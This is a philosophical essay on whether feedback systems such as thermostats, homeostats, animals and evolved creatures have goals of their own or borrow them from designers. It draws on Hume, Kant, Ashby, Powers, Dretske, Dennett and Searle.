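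Philo's argument is awkward for both sides of the dispute about feedback. If someone explains every set point by another set point, Philo can say that the question has only moved. But he also asks why ideas should be able to fall into order by themselves if matter can't. Similarly, a critic who stops at the engineer has to explain why a set point can't have a value that nobody gave it, if the engineer can have a goal that nobody gave her.

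Philo also mocks the philosophers who said that bread nourishes people by its nutritive faculty. A critic who ends the regress of designers with a want that is not feedback, but doesn't explain that want, is likewise saying only that the engineer wants things by her faculty of wanting. Taylor tried to explain more by appealing to belief and desire, and Jonas by appealing to need.

In *The Critique of Judgement*, Kant puts the maker outside the machine, much as Jonas does. One wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it. A being outside the watch, who had an idea of the whole, produced the wheels. So a watch cannot replace a missing part, repair itself or make more watches, all of which Kant expects living things to do.

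He also explains how the idea of an outcome can be a cause without the future acting on the past. A house causes the rent its owner collects, but the thought of that rent led someone to build the house. In the same way, the thought of a sunken ship led somebody to build the torpedo. Premise 3 explains the wiring by a want in this sense.

In *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that the laws of physics and chemistry leave open the shapes and positions of a machine's parts. He called these the machine's boundary conditions, and said that an engineer harnesses the laws by setting those conditions. For example, heat leaks from the room by the same laws whether or not the heater's wires are crossed, so we cannot tell from the laws alone which wiring is right. But Polanyi thought that living things also have boundary conditions, although no engineer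 shaped them. His point therefore supports the idea that wiring needs some explanation beyond the laws, but not that this explanation has to be a want.

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1968) asked in *General System Theory* where the machines come from if animals are machines. Descartes could answer that God built them. Without God, we have to explain how machines could arise from undirected physical and chemical events, even though clocks and steam engines do not grow by themselves. An answer to this question would not have satisfied Jonas. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) notes in *The meaning of life* that Jonas thought both Bertalanffy's theory of systems and Wiener's cybernetics were reductionist.

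### When an endless series does harm

Cleanthes replies to Philo that in ordinary life we can name the cause of an event without being able to name the cause of that cause, and nobody thinks this is an objection to the explanation. He is surely right about ordinary life. If the dial reads 20 because the tenant liked a warm room, we have explained the reading, even if we don't know why she liked warm rooms.

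Even an endless chain of such causes may be harmless. Suppose every hen hatched from an egg laid by an earlier hen, and there was never a first hen. We might still want to know why there are any hens at all, but each hen would have a cause, and none would be less of a hen because the chain had no beginning.

An order that travels down a chain of command is different. The torpedo officer fires because the captain told him to, and the captain gave the order because an admiral told him to. If each of them has the authority to order the firing only because someone higher up passed it on, and everybody in the chain is only passing the order on, nobody has ordered the sinking of the ship. Adding more admirals wouldn't change that.

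Kant noticed something like this in nature. When the sea withdrew from parts of northern Europe, it left behind sand, in which pine trees grow well. Kant asks whether the sand was there for the sake of the pines. He says we can call something a purpose of nature because of its usefulness to another thing only if that other thing is itself a purpose of nature, and we can never settle this merely by looking at nature. Sheep need grass and wolves need sheep, but we can't conclude from this that the grass is there for the sake of anything.

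The regress of designers is damaging only if goals are like orders, so that a set point counts as a goal only because somebody earlier wanted the outcome. Every goal in the series is then derived from an earlier one, and somebody must have had a goal that did not come from anyone else. If an engineer merely causes a set point, as a hen causes an egg, then even an endless series of engineers does not affect whether the last device has a goal. It has one if having a goal consists in behaving as it does.

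Philo's last reply to Cleanthes contains a more practical test. He says that scientists rightly explain particular effects by more general causes, even when they cannot explain those causes, but they do not explain one particular thing by another that is just as hard to account for. The engineer's want is a good explanation of why the dial reads 20. But if her want is only another set point, it does not help explain what wanting is, even if she were the only engineer who had ever lived. Because the explanation already fails at the first step, Jonas's argument loses nothing by leaving out the infinite series.

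Defenders of feedback can use Philo's test too. They explain wanting by a kind of circuit found in rats, drivers and thermostats, not by an earlier want, and such a circuit is a general cause of the sort Philo approves of. Not knowing where a particular set point came from would then be no worse than not knowing why the tenant liked warm rooms. The critic can resist this only by insisting that a set point's origin affects whether it is a goal at all.

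### Winning on control and the first premise

Premise 1 depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal", although it looks like the least controversial of the four. On a closely related problem, the philosopher of science Jason Winning asks in *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* whether an explanation that mentions control can still be mechanistic. A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by its parts, what they are doing at the time and how they fit together, without mentioning designers or goals. Yet biologists who give such explanations often say that one part controls another, and control seems to involve a goal.

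He answers that it can if the control is closed-ended, meaning that the controller has a fixed relation between input and output. An open-ended controller reliably does whatever is appropriate in all sorts of circumstances, and does so because it is appropriate. An explanation that uses open-ended control therefore assumes a purpose without explaining it.

Winning gives the example of fumarase, an enzyme that takes part in respiration. The enzyme reacts with fumaric acid and has no way of looking for something better. A biologist would obviously be wrong to say that fumarase does whatever would best help respiration, and that it would react with some other molecule if that were more helpful.

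In a subtler example, two imaginary laboratories disagree about the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards some chemicals. As the background concentration of a chemical rises, the bacterium becomes less sensitive to it, roughly in proportion. Laboratory X has found the group of proteins responsible but doesn't know how they do this. It proposes to predict what they will do by working out what would be best for the bacterium. Laboratory Y objects, and Winning agrees because no bacterium could have machinery that considers what is best for it. If laboratory X said only that the proteins lower the sensitivity in a certain proportion, its explanation would be mechanistic but incomplete. As far as the proteins' own features go, it would then be an accident that the proportion is also close to the best one.

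Winning treats set points in the same way. A researcher may call a loop's set point its goal, but the word adds nothing to the explanation. The loop's tendency to approach that value is an ordinary causal disposition, like sugar's tendency to dissolve. The idea that the quantity *should* move towards that value does not help explain how it gets there.

If a goal is just a disposition of this kind, then premise 1 is true, because the set point and the wiring determine where the room's temperature will go. But the disposition belongs to the device itself. The engineer's wants explain how the device came to have it, and the device would still have it if the parts had fallen together by chance.

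If a goal is what the device is supposed to do, then the heater with the crossed wires still has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, and is failing. In that case a goal may well depend on what somebody wanted. But premise 1 is then false, because the heater's set point and wiring drive the room away from 20 degrees and so do not determine that goal.

So the argument works only if "goal" means a disposition in premise 1 and something more in the conclusion that the goal was borrowed. A critic can repair it by saying that the set point and the wiring fix only what the device tends to do, and that the engineer's want turns this tendency into a goal. The repaired argument is consistent, but it assumes that a feedback system's goals must come from somebody's wants, which anyone who thinks feedback is enough will deny.

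Winning's distinction also makes premise 4 harder for defenders of feedback. When we say a person is in control, he points out, we usually mean open-ended control. An engineer who finds that a thermostat is too close to the fireplace will move it to another wall. If there is no other wall, she will think of something else, perhaps a screen or a sensor in the study. Saying that her wanting is feedback implies that enough closed-ended loops, suitably connected, amount to open-ended control. The driver's hierarchy is a start, but it shows only how loops correct for ruts and stiff steering, not how the engineer thinks of using a screen.

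If somebody managed to explain the engineer in this way, her goals would not appear in the explanation, but it wouldn't follow that she had none. Winning mentions that we can explain the result of a tug-of-war by the forces that the two teams exert on the rope, and set aside the fact that each team wants to win. So it is a mistake to argue that a torpedo has no purpose because we can explain its course without mentioning one, since the same argument might one day apply to the commander.

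### Ways to deny a premise

Anyone who wants to keep the feedback account has to reject part of the argument. Powers and Rosenblueth consider a goal's origin irrelevant, so they can accept all the argument's claims about the history of thermostats and reject only the principle that feedback goals are borrowed. This is the simplest reply, but it implies that the torpedo has the goal of reaching the ship in the same sense as the commander does. Any important difference between them must then lie in something other than having a goal.

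Another reply accepts that goals need a source outside the system, but denies premise 3's claim that the source must want something. Kant describes a man who finds a regular hexagon in the sand of a country that seems uninhabited. The man concludes that a mind was responsible, because it seems overwhelmingly unlikely that the wind, the sea or an animal drew it. His conclusion is sensible as long as he knows of no mindless process that makes such figures. But Kant explains the beautiful shapes of snow crystals by chemistry in the same book, so he knew that a regular shape alone does not prove there was a maker.

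For living things, people usually cite natural selection as the mindless process. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* compares the environment to a sculptor's chisel, which removes what does not fit and has no vision of the statue. The essay says that the comparison does not extend to the sculptor who would normally hold the chisel. People who give this reply have to show that a process with no goal, and no designer guiding it, can produce something with a goal and not merely a disposition.

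One can also deny premise 2 and say that the source need not lie outside the system, as Winning (2019) does in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*. He holds that fairly simple biological mechanisms can give a system its own perspective, from which some of its activity counts as working properly and some does not. Whether a thing is an agent then depends on whether it can have the right kind of perspective, not on how an engineer or any other observer regards it.

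But placing the source of the set point inside the system does not by itself end the regress. Another loop with its own set point would only take over the engineer's role, and its set point would need explaining too. Powers's reorganisation is supposed to avoid this, because trial and error can produce a set point that was not specified in advance.

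## Control systems that rewire themselves by trial and error

Trial and error differs from an additional control loop because it doesn't aim for any particular wiring. An inner loop corrects errors, and an outer process changes the inner loop's connections at random whenever an essential variable, such as blood sugar, goes out of bounds. The changes stop when the variable is back within bounds.

### The homeostat

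In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby asked how a nervous system could acquire the right connections without anything outside the animal and its surroundings arranging them. He began with machines whose parts can jump from one setting to another. The setting determines how the machine behaves, and if that behaviour carries the machine to a limit, the setting jumps. If the new setting also leads to a limit, it jumps again. The jumps can stop only when the machine reaches a setting that keeps it away from the limits. Ashby called such a machine ultrastable if it had a large enough supply of settings.

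Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test the reasoning. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that could swing to either side of a central position. Each unit produced a current in proportion to its magnet's deviation and sent it to the other three units, where coils turned the current into a push on their magnets. Every magnet therefore affected every other, and the effects of its own movement came back to it. Each connection had one control for the direction of the push and another for how much of the current got through.

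With some settings of these controls, the four magnets moved to the centre and returned there if anyone pushed them away. With others, a small deviation grew faster and faster, as it does in the room where an installer has crossed the heater's wires.

Ashby could adjust the controls by hand or leave the job to four stepping switches, one for each unit. Each switch had 25 positions, and each position put different values into the circuit. Ashby took these values from a published table of random numbers. Together, the switches had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

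The stopping rule used a relay. When a magnet had swung about 45 degrees from the centre, the current was strong enough to close the relay, and that unit's switch then moved on by one position at regular intervals until the magnet came back. No part of the machine calculated which position would be better, and the switch could move past a good one. In one of Ashby's diagrams, the third setting would be stable from most starting points, but the system is at a point from which that setting carries it further out, so it moves on to a fourth.

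The simplest trial used a single unit connected to itself. Ashby pushed the magnet aside and it returned to the centre. When he reversed the connection, the magnet moved away from the centre until the switch changed position, and the first new position happened to bring it back. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed and the fourth worked. In a trial with two units, he reversed the effect of the first on the second, and the machine became stable again after a switch reversed the effect of the second on the first.

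After Ashby finished the machine, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable until the switches reached a combination that worked. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, so the new settings must have depended on it. Ashby had not thought of the fibre while building the machine, so he could not have designed the machine to handle it.

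He compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level as long as somebody has connected it the right way round to the flaps that roll the plane. With the connection reversed, the pilot keeps making every roll worse. A homeostat in its place would do the same only until the roll reached the limit. Its switches would then change the connection until the plane levelled, provided it was flying high enough to recover in time.

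Ashby thought this greatly reduced the designer's work. To make a system of a thousand variables stable, a designer would normally have to get at least a thousand adjustments right, whereas an ultrastable system needs a specification of about six items. But the system's search for a stable setting can still take a very long time. Suppose a system has a hundred connections, each with an even chance of pushing the right way, and is stable only if they all do. Only one setting in 2¹⁰⁰ works, and at a million trials a second the search would take about three million times the age of the universe. If the connections could be settled one at a time, about two hundred trials would be enough. So random rewiring is plausible for a brain only if most failures are local, or if success comes in degrees.

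### Stentor, the rat and the dog

Ashby's first living example was Stentor, a single-celled animal that lives in a tube and draws in food with beating hairs. The biologist Herbert Jennings let grains of a red dye drift onto it. At first the animal carried on as usual. Then it bent to one side, then briefly reversed the current, and finally contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the dye again, it contracted at once, without the earlier steps. After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it broke loose and swam away.

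Jennings concluded that an injured organism keeps changing its behaviour until something relieves the injury, if anything can. Ashby thought this description was correct but lacked a physical explanation, which he believed ultrastability supplied. Ultrastability explains very well why the changes stop. But Ashby also defined trial and error so that each trial has no special relation to the one before it and is only different, not better. Stentor, however, usually tries low-effort responses first and leaves its tube last, which looks like a useful order that something had already arranged.

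The psychologist Hobart Mowrer put rats in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that turned off the current. A rat would jump, squeal and bite the bars until it happened to press the pedal. After about ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal. According to Ashby, the shocks kept changing the connections between the rat's skin and its muscles, and the changes could stop only when a shock to the paws made the rat press the pedal.

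Ashby also describes an experiment that changed only whether a dog could prevent a shock. At first, the experimenters sounded a tone and shocked the dog's leg whatever the dog did. After a few sessions, the tone alone made the dog struggle with its whole body. They then gave the shock only if the dog failed to raise its foot, and the struggling soon narrowed to a neat lift of the leg. The tone and the shock were the same as before, so the new link from the dog's movement to the shock probably made the difference.

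Ashby wanted to prove that organisms must be ultrastable. He argued that if an animal behaves regularly in one way and later regularly in another, something inside it must have changed and then stayed constant. This seems right, and by his definition an animal with enough parts that change in this way is already ultrastable. But the definition doesn't specify when the parts change. To show that they change only when something drives the animal out of its normal state, Ashby had to assume that it adapts by trial and error, and that the trials begin when something irritates it and end at the first relief. So he left open how much learning works this way.

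Dennett calls animals that learn like this Skinnerian creatures, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) explains that they stand one storey above Dennett's Darwinian creatures, which can adapt only through mutation and natural selection.

### Powers's version

Powers turned the same idea into a theory of learning. In his account, an animal inherits set points for certain bodily quantities, which he called intrinsic. When these quantities stray from their set points, the animal's learned loops begin to change at random, and the changes die down as the quantities return. This process, which he called reorganisation, can alter a learned loop's set point as well as its wiring.

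For Powers, food removes the error that was driving changes in a hungry rat's control loops, so the rat keeps the loops it had at that moment. Most psychologists of the time would have said instead that food strengthens whatever the rat did just before it ate. In the preface to *Living Control Systems*, Powers complains that life scientists would welcome a theory about what modifies reinforcement, but not one that says, in effect, that reinforcement does not exist.

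The thermostat can illustrate what reorganisation explains. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and the room must stay between 10 and 30. Whenever the room is outside those limits, the system picks one of three dial settings and one of three gains at random, and keeps them long enough for the room to return to the range if that combination can bring it back. One of the gains is the −9 produced by crossing the wires. The equation for the heater gives the temperature at which the room would settle under each combination.

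| Dial | Gain −9 | Gain 3 | Gain 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | runs away | 3.75 degrees | 4.5 degrees |
| 20 | runs away | 15 degrees | 18 degrees |
| 35 | runs away | 26.25 degrees | 31.5 degrees |

Three of the nine combinations keep the room within the limits, so the system needs three draws on average. It keeps the first combination that works, even if another would be more comfortable. If it stops at a dial setting of 35 and a gain of 3, we can explain why the set point is 35 without mentioning anyone who wanted 35 degrees. That temperature would be too hot, and the system keeps the setting only because this heater is too weak to reach it. The random draws have also corrected the crossed wires, but they didn't produce the limits of 10 and 30.

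Powers thought that reorganisation might work more efficiently, in the way the bacterium *E. coli* swims. The bacterium keeps going while conditions improve and tumbles into a random new direction when they get worse. An animal's connections could likewise keep changing in the same direction while the intrinsic error was shrinking, and change direction at random when it grew. This would help with the system of a hundred connections. If the error varies smoothly with the connections' strengths, about half of all small changes reduce it, however many connections there are. With a hundred connections, a helpful change reduces the error, on average, by about 8 percent as much as the best change of the same size would, so improvement is slow but feasible. The outer process does, however, have to detect whether things are getting better or worse, whereas Ashby's relay had only to detect that a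 magnet was too far out.

### The electrician and the jay

Dretske counts a thermostat's wiring among the structuring causes of its behaviour, because the wiring is why a drop in temperature turns on the heater rather than opening the garage door. He also counts the electrician's earlier work installing it.

The electrician used a metal strip that bends as it cools, because the bending indicates the temperature. So what the strip indicates helps to explain why it controls the heater, but only because the electrician knew what it indicates. Dretske thinks that in an animal that learns, what an internal state indicates can help to explain the state's effects without any designer knowing about it. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* argues that facts about what a state represents can structure behaviour that biological events trigger.

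Suppose a young jay sees a monarch butterfly. The orange and black wings put its visual system into a certain state, M, which makes it peck. The jay eats the butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. After the illness its neural connections are different, so when light from another monarch's wings triggers M, the jay turns away. A physiologist could describe every step without mentioning butterflies. But to explain why M now has this effect, she would have to say that the jay was in state M when it ate something that made it ill.

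M's correlation with the poison also makes the new habit last. If M came and went at random, the jay would still eat monarchs whenever M was absent and fall ill, so its connections would keep changing. If M occurred at the sight of every insect, the jay would turn away from all of them and go hungry, and its connections would again keep changing.

A harmless butterfly with similar wings will also trigger M, and the jay will miss a meal. It seems natural to call this a mistake by the jay, and to say it is a mistake because of the jay's own history, not because of anybody's plans for it.

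Critics of Dretske doubt that the general fact that M indicates monarchs ever caused anything. One meal and the illness that followed changed the jay's connections, and would have changed them in the same way if that monarch had been the only poisonous one in the wood. The critics have a point, especially about avoidance, because a jay that turns away from monarchs never finds out whether the rest are poisonous. Trial and error will remove a habit of eating poisonous butterflies, but it may never remove a habit of refusing good food if the jay has enough else to eat. So the jay's history may not settle whether M means "monarch", "poisonous" or just "orange and black", but it does explain, without appeal to an electrician, why M makes the jay turn away.

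Purely random rewiring also explains this example poorly. A jay that learns from a single meal cannot be trying thousands of settings. Something must direct the change to the connection that was active when the jay ate, and that mechanism was there before the meal.

### Where the limits come from

One objection is that the outer process did not choose its own test of success either. In the homeostat, the test is a relay that closes at about 45 degrees. Ashby put it there, and turning to 50 degrees does not harm the magnet.

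In one demonstration, Ashby trained the homeostat by pushing the first magnet and watching the second. If the second moved the same way, he forced the third to an extreme position, which set the switches moving. He had to do this twice. On the third test and the two after it, the second magnet moved the opposite way from the first. The homeostat now followed a rule, but Ashby had chosen that rule and could just as easily have trained it to do the reverse.

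Ashby points out that an experimenter plays two roles, first deciding on the rules and then carrying them out as part of the machinery. A simple object can take over the second role. A pike that dashes at minnows behind a sheet of glass hits its nose every time, without anyone intervening. A dog whose owner punishes it for jumping on the chairs is a mixed case. It learns to stay off them because punishment hurts, which is a fact about the dog, but the owner chose the rule.

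Essential variables differ from the homeostat's relay in that an animal dies if they go too far. Ashby notes that the connections therefore have to start changing while the variables are still some way from the fatal level. But the fact that one level of blood sugar is fatal does not trigger a change at a safer level. Something must have set the trigger at that safer level, and for most such triggers the usual explanation is evolution.

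Psychologists and computer scientists both study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act so as to get as much reward as it can over time. The reward is a number that the agent receives after its actions. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, observe that in machine learning a researcher decides what earns reward. She might reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly and penalise it for breaking traffic laws. Nobody assigns rewards to an animal. When it eats an apple, it receives only a sensation, the taste, and has to give that sensation a value itself. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

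Juechems and Summerfield accept that evolution has provided mechanisms for needs such as hunger and fatigue. But a reward's value also depends on the state of whoever receives it. A theorist can treat hunger as part of the agent's surroundings. Juechems and Summerfield find this harder to do with the moods and moral attitudes that make a hamburger worth less to someone nervous about an exam, or to a vegetarian. Some researchers have built agents that also reward themselves, for example for exploring. In most of this work, though, the agent's own rewards supplement those the researcher provides, so the question of where rewards come from is only partly answered.

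Juechems and Summerfield suggest that an action is rewarding to the extent that it reduces an animal's overall distance from its set points, taking all its needs together. Suppose a monkey is one unit short of food and three units short of water. If we measure distance in a straight line, the monkey is √10, or about 3.16, from its set points. A unit of food would reduce the distance to 3, and a unit of water would reduce it to √5, or about 2.24. A unit of water is therefore nearly six times as rewarding as a unit of food, though water will stop being rewarding once the monkey has drunk enough. Juechems and Summerfield think people also learn set points for things such as financial security and moral worth.

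They say this avoids the reward paradox, since the reward no longer has to come from outside. It does explain why the same drink is worth a lot in the morning and nothing by noon. But the set points now determine what counts as a reward, as the researcher's points did before. If a woman acquired a set point for money because money had helped her stay warm and fed, she already had set points for warmth and food. The first set points in the series cannot have been learned this way, and neither can Powers's intrinsic set points.

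### Ashby against self-organisation

Ashby came to deny that anything organises itself. If he was right, we cannot avoid the difficulty by saying that the animal does. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), he set out to show that a strictly determinate machine could still undergo spontaneous changes of organisation, but in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) he argued that, strictly speaking, no machine changes its own organisation.

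Ashby defined a machine's organisation as the rule that takes each of its states to the next. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook, sets out the argument. Suppose a machine seems to switch from one rule to another. If its own state caused the switch, a single longer rule covered both stages all along, and its organisation never changed. If something outside caused the switch, the machine didn't reorganise itself. And if we count the outside thing as part of the machine, a single unchanging rule again covers both stages.

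In the homeostat, for example, the organisation of the four magnets changes each time a switch moves, but the switches do the rewiring, not the magnets. The magnets and switches together form a system of eight variables that follow one rule from beginning to end, so the machine as a whole is never rewired. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes Ashby's conclusion that for a system to organise itself, "the self must be enlarged" to include an outside agent.

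The notebook's author replies, surely rightly, that this isn't what most people mean by self-organisation. When we say that a rat has reorganised its behaviour, we usually mean that the change took place inside the rat. Still, Ashby's argument supports one premise of the argument from the engineer, that something outside a control loop fixed its wiring, if we mean the inner loop alone. It doesn't support the premise that this something wanted the outcome, since in the homeostat it was a switch stepping through random numbers.

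Ashby wanted the homeostat to become stable, which explains why it had switches. His aim doesn't explain why a switch stopped at the fourth position and not the third, since he had no idea which position would work. Ashby (1956) held that a machine that can use information from its own experience can come to show more design than its designer put into it, because the environment supplies the rest. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster went further and argued that only organisms and their environments taken together organise themselves.

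### Which way round the stopping rule goes

The designer of an ultrastable machine still has to supply a set of possible wirings, some limits, and a rule that changes the wiring outside those limits and keeps it the same inside them. If Ashby had reversed the rule by connecting the relay backwards, the switches would have moved while the magnets were near the centre and stayed put while they were far out. The machine would then have switched out of every stable setting and kept the first one that drove the magnets away from the centre.

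This backward homeostat would have been just as selective as the real one. Ashby would have agreed. Principia Cybernetica Web quotes him as saying that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection." In that sense, a stone that rolls to the bottom of a valley has selected the bottom, even though nobody chose a test for it to pass. But if selection means only this, we have no grounds for saying that the real homeostat succeeded and the backward one failed.

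So trial and error pushes the regress of designers back a long way. It can explain a learned set point and the wiring that goes with it without assuming that anybody wanted either. It leaves fewer things unexplained, and they are not wants. In an animal, they are mainly the bounds on a few bodily quantities and the rule that its habits change when those quantities go out of bounds and persist when they don't. Random change cannot explain why the animal has this rule rather than the opposite one. An animal with the opposite rule would drop the habits that fed it, keep the ones that made it ill, and probably leave no young.

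## Natural selection as a designer without purposes

Natural selection is the usual explanation of why animals drop habits that make them ill. Inherited differences become more common if they help animals leave offspring. A defender of feedback can end the series of designers with this process, which shapes control systems but has no goals.

Cziko planned *The Things We Do* around this idea, pairing Darwin with the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard. Bernard saw that the body regulates its own internal conditions. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* counts this as the first of three steps towards explaining purposeful behaviour in material terms. The second was the cyberneticists' idea of circular causation, and the third was working out how purposes operate and where they come from.

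Roughly, Bernard's lesson explains how an animal reaches its goals, and Darwin's explains why it has them. When a fox gets cold, she shivers until she is warm again, and a feedback loop explains the shivering. It doesn't explain why she has a loop that warms her in the cold rather than one that chills her. She has it because, in her ancestors' litters, the pups that controlled their temperature badly left fewer descendants. Cziko also applies Darwin's lesson to trial-and-error learning, which he treats as variation and selection inside a single animal.

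Selection therefore addresses the second of the three questions about the heated room: why the loop works towards this temperature and not another. There is much more disagreement about whether it also explains whose goal the temperature is.

### Teleonomy

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomy" for the goal-directedness of living things. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the term was meant to separate an objective and useful idea from discredited ones, such as the idea that evolution itself follows a plan. A salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched has a goal, even though the evolutionary process that produced salmon does not.

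Okasha adds that the biologists who took up the word did not all define it the same way. Pittendrigh offered it as a description, so that biologists could say a system was organised towards an end without committing themselves to a final cause. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr included a cause in his definition. For Mayr, an evolved program, mainly one written in DNA, guides a teleonomic process to an endpoint, where it stops. The program exists before the process begins, so the future doesn't have to affect the present. Learning can modify some programs, which Mayr called open.

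Critics object that the word "teleonomic" covers two different concepts. A stag's antlers were shaped by selection and have a function, so they fit a broad use of the word that covers all adaptations. But Mayr excluded them because antlers don't do anything that could have an endpoint. Okasha agrees that it makes sense to ask what antlers are for but not what their goal is. The philosopher Ernest Nagel complained that Mayr's definition also included the knee jerk, which is programmed but hardly seems to aim at anything. Someone who calls a behaviour teleonomic may therefore mean that selection shaped it or that a program is running it now. Cziko's pairing distinguishes these two meanings better than the word does.

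Mayr also disagreed with Rosenblueth and his colleagues. He accepted that negative feedback often helps a process reach its endpoint despite disturbances, but thought that it only improves precision and that what matters is the program that starts the process. His account handles the frog's strike more easily than the 1943 paper did, since the strike is over before any correction can arrive. But it relies on the idea of a genetic program, which Okasha finds questionable, and saying that a program encodes a goal doesn't explain how the goal got there.

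### A set point that evolves

We can follow selection changing a goal in a simple model that uses invented numbers and a standard equation from population genetics. Each animal has a temperature set point that stays fixed for life. The set points average 30 degrees, but 37 is best for survival. Their total variance is 2. Half of this is genetic, and the rest comes from accidents of growth that offspring do not inherit.

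An animal's chance of surviving falls away on both sides of 37 in the shape of a bell curve. The model measures the width of the curve by its variance, here 48. With this width, an animal whose set point is 30 has about 60 percent of the chance that an animal at 37 has. The average then changes in each generation by

```
change in mean = G × (best − mean) / (W + P)
```

where G is the genetic variance, P the total variance and W the selection width. In the first generation this gives 1 × (37 − 30)/50, or 0.14 degrees.

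Animals with higher set points survive more often, so the average set point rises from 30 degrees at birth to 30.28 among the survivors. Their young inherit only half of this gain, because only half of the variance is genetic, and average 30.14. The gap is now 6.86 degrees. If the variances stay the same, each generation closes 2 percent of the remaining gap, so half of the original gap has gone after about 34 generations and 90 percent after about 114.

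A proportional heater follows the same rule, since it supplies heat in proportion to the difference between the set point and the room's temperature. Selection can also leave a standing error, as the heater does. Suppose that 1 percent of each new generation comes from a neighbouring population that still averages 30 degrees. These immigrants pull the average down, as heat leaking through the walls cools the room, and the average settles at about 34.65 degrees.

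### Whether selection is another control loop

If selection is a control loop and 37 is its set point, the critic can ask who set it, and the regress starts again. The equation cannot settle whether selection is a control loop, because a cup of coffee also cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's, and nobody thinks the coffee is trying to reach room temperature. Nagel's account of goals, which is close to the cybernetic one, had the same trouble with a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any side. Okasha reports that Nagel added a condition to exclude such cases, but finds the condition somewhat obscure.

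A thermostat has a sensor, which anyone can fool with a lit match, and the worker at the nitroglycerin factory could fool his thermometer by holding it under a cold tap. Natural selection lacks this part of a feedback loop, because nothing in the population measures the gap between 30 and 37 degrees. Animals with poor set points die more often, and their deaths change the average set point directly.

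The population doesn't store the number 37 anywhere either, but a system can hold a value steady without storing it. A heater made from a constant supply and a brake holds a room's temperature steady in this way. Somebody had to choose the heater's supply and brake, whereas in the population 37 is best because of facts such as how fast enzymes work and how much food it takes to stay warm.

Another difference is that a colder room makes the heater work harder, but an average that is too low does not make a population produce more mutations that raise it. Selection can act only on the genetic differences that happen to exist. If every animal had the same genes, G would be zero, and the average would stay at 30 however many of them died.

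No animal in the model corrects its own set point. An animal born with a set point of 30 degrees keeps it until it dies, and the average rises only because animals with higher set points replace it. In Powers's reorganisation, by contrast, an animal's own wiring changes when its blood sugar is wrong.

Heylighen and Joslyn's distinction between control and mere stability seems more useful here than classifying systems only by how they respond to disturbances. Each animal works to hold its own temperature, but the population does no further work to hold its average, which settles near 37 as an unheated room settles at the temperature outdoors. Someone who prefers the other classification may still want to call this feedback, because the average would climb back towards 37 if a breeder lowered it for a few generations and then left the animals alone.

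Whether we call natural selection a feedback loop may not matter much to the regress. If we do, the critic asks who chose a body temperature of 37°C. The answer is that the properties of enzymes and the difficulty of getting food made it the best temperature, which leaves no further setting for anyone to choose.

Selection also avoids the problem of the backward homeostat. Ashby had to choose which way round to connect his relay, but nobody has to make that choice for selection, because animals that leave more young than others always contribute more to the next generation. Selection replaces much of the engineer's work, but it cannot begin until there are living things that reproduce and pass on their differences.

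### The sleeper and his robot

Dennett argued that selection also shows that our goals are those of our genes. He called us their "survival machines", a phrase he took from the biologist Richard Dawkins. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) described his surprise that philosophers had dismissed this idea as too radical, since the biology behind it was not controversial.

His argument begins with a man who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. A capsule can keep him asleep until 2401, but it needs power and protection for more than four hundred years. He could fix it in one well-chosen place, like a plant, but then somebody might build a road through it. So he puts it inside a mobile robot. Because he will be unconscious, the robot has to find energy, detect danger and make its own plans. It also has to judge when to cooperate with other sleepers' robots, if there are any. It may spend a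 century on a project of its own, and another robot may even persuade it to abandon him.

Many philosophers would say that this robot has only derived goals. It looks for energy because its owner wanted to live, much as Jonas's torpedo follows the ship because a commander wanted it sunk. Dennett accepts this for the sake of argument and then applies the same description to us. Genes cannot act quickly or intelligently to preserve themselves. They last because they build bodies that can, and some of those bodies take up projects that do the genes no good, just as the robot may desert its owner. Our goals are therefore derived from those of our genes if the robot's are derived from its owner's.

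But genes don't want anything, and Dennett asks how our literal purposes could depend on metaphorical ones. He replies that the designer is the whole process of selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, since the chick will then get all the food, but the chick doesn't know the reason and selection doesn't represent it. Dennett thinks the chain of derived purposes should end in a process of this kind, which is close to what Hume's Philo recommended.

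### Searle and Fodor on borrowing from nobody

The philosopher John Searle agrees that selection has no purposes but draws the opposite conclusion. He distinguishes features of the world that depend on people's attitudes, such as money, from those that do not, such as mountains. In *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy*, Searle (2014) holds that conscious minds create all the features that depend on attitudes but do not themselves depend on anyone's attitudes, and that brain processes cause consciousness.

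On this view, the robot's purpose resembles the value of a banknote, since the robot is a protector because its owner treats it as one. Natural selection doesn't treat anything as having a purpose. Searle thinks Darwin replaced purposes with explanations at two levels, how a trait works and what advantage it gave. An animal shivers because cold affects certain nerves, and it has those nerves because animals that shivered left more young. In earlier work he wrote that Darwin's great contribution was to take purpose out of evolution, so it is a mistake to look to evolution for the purposes of minds.

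The reply is that a derived purpose comes from some earlier purpose, and natural selection has no purposes. So our purposes are not derived from selection, and if no other designer made us, they are original.

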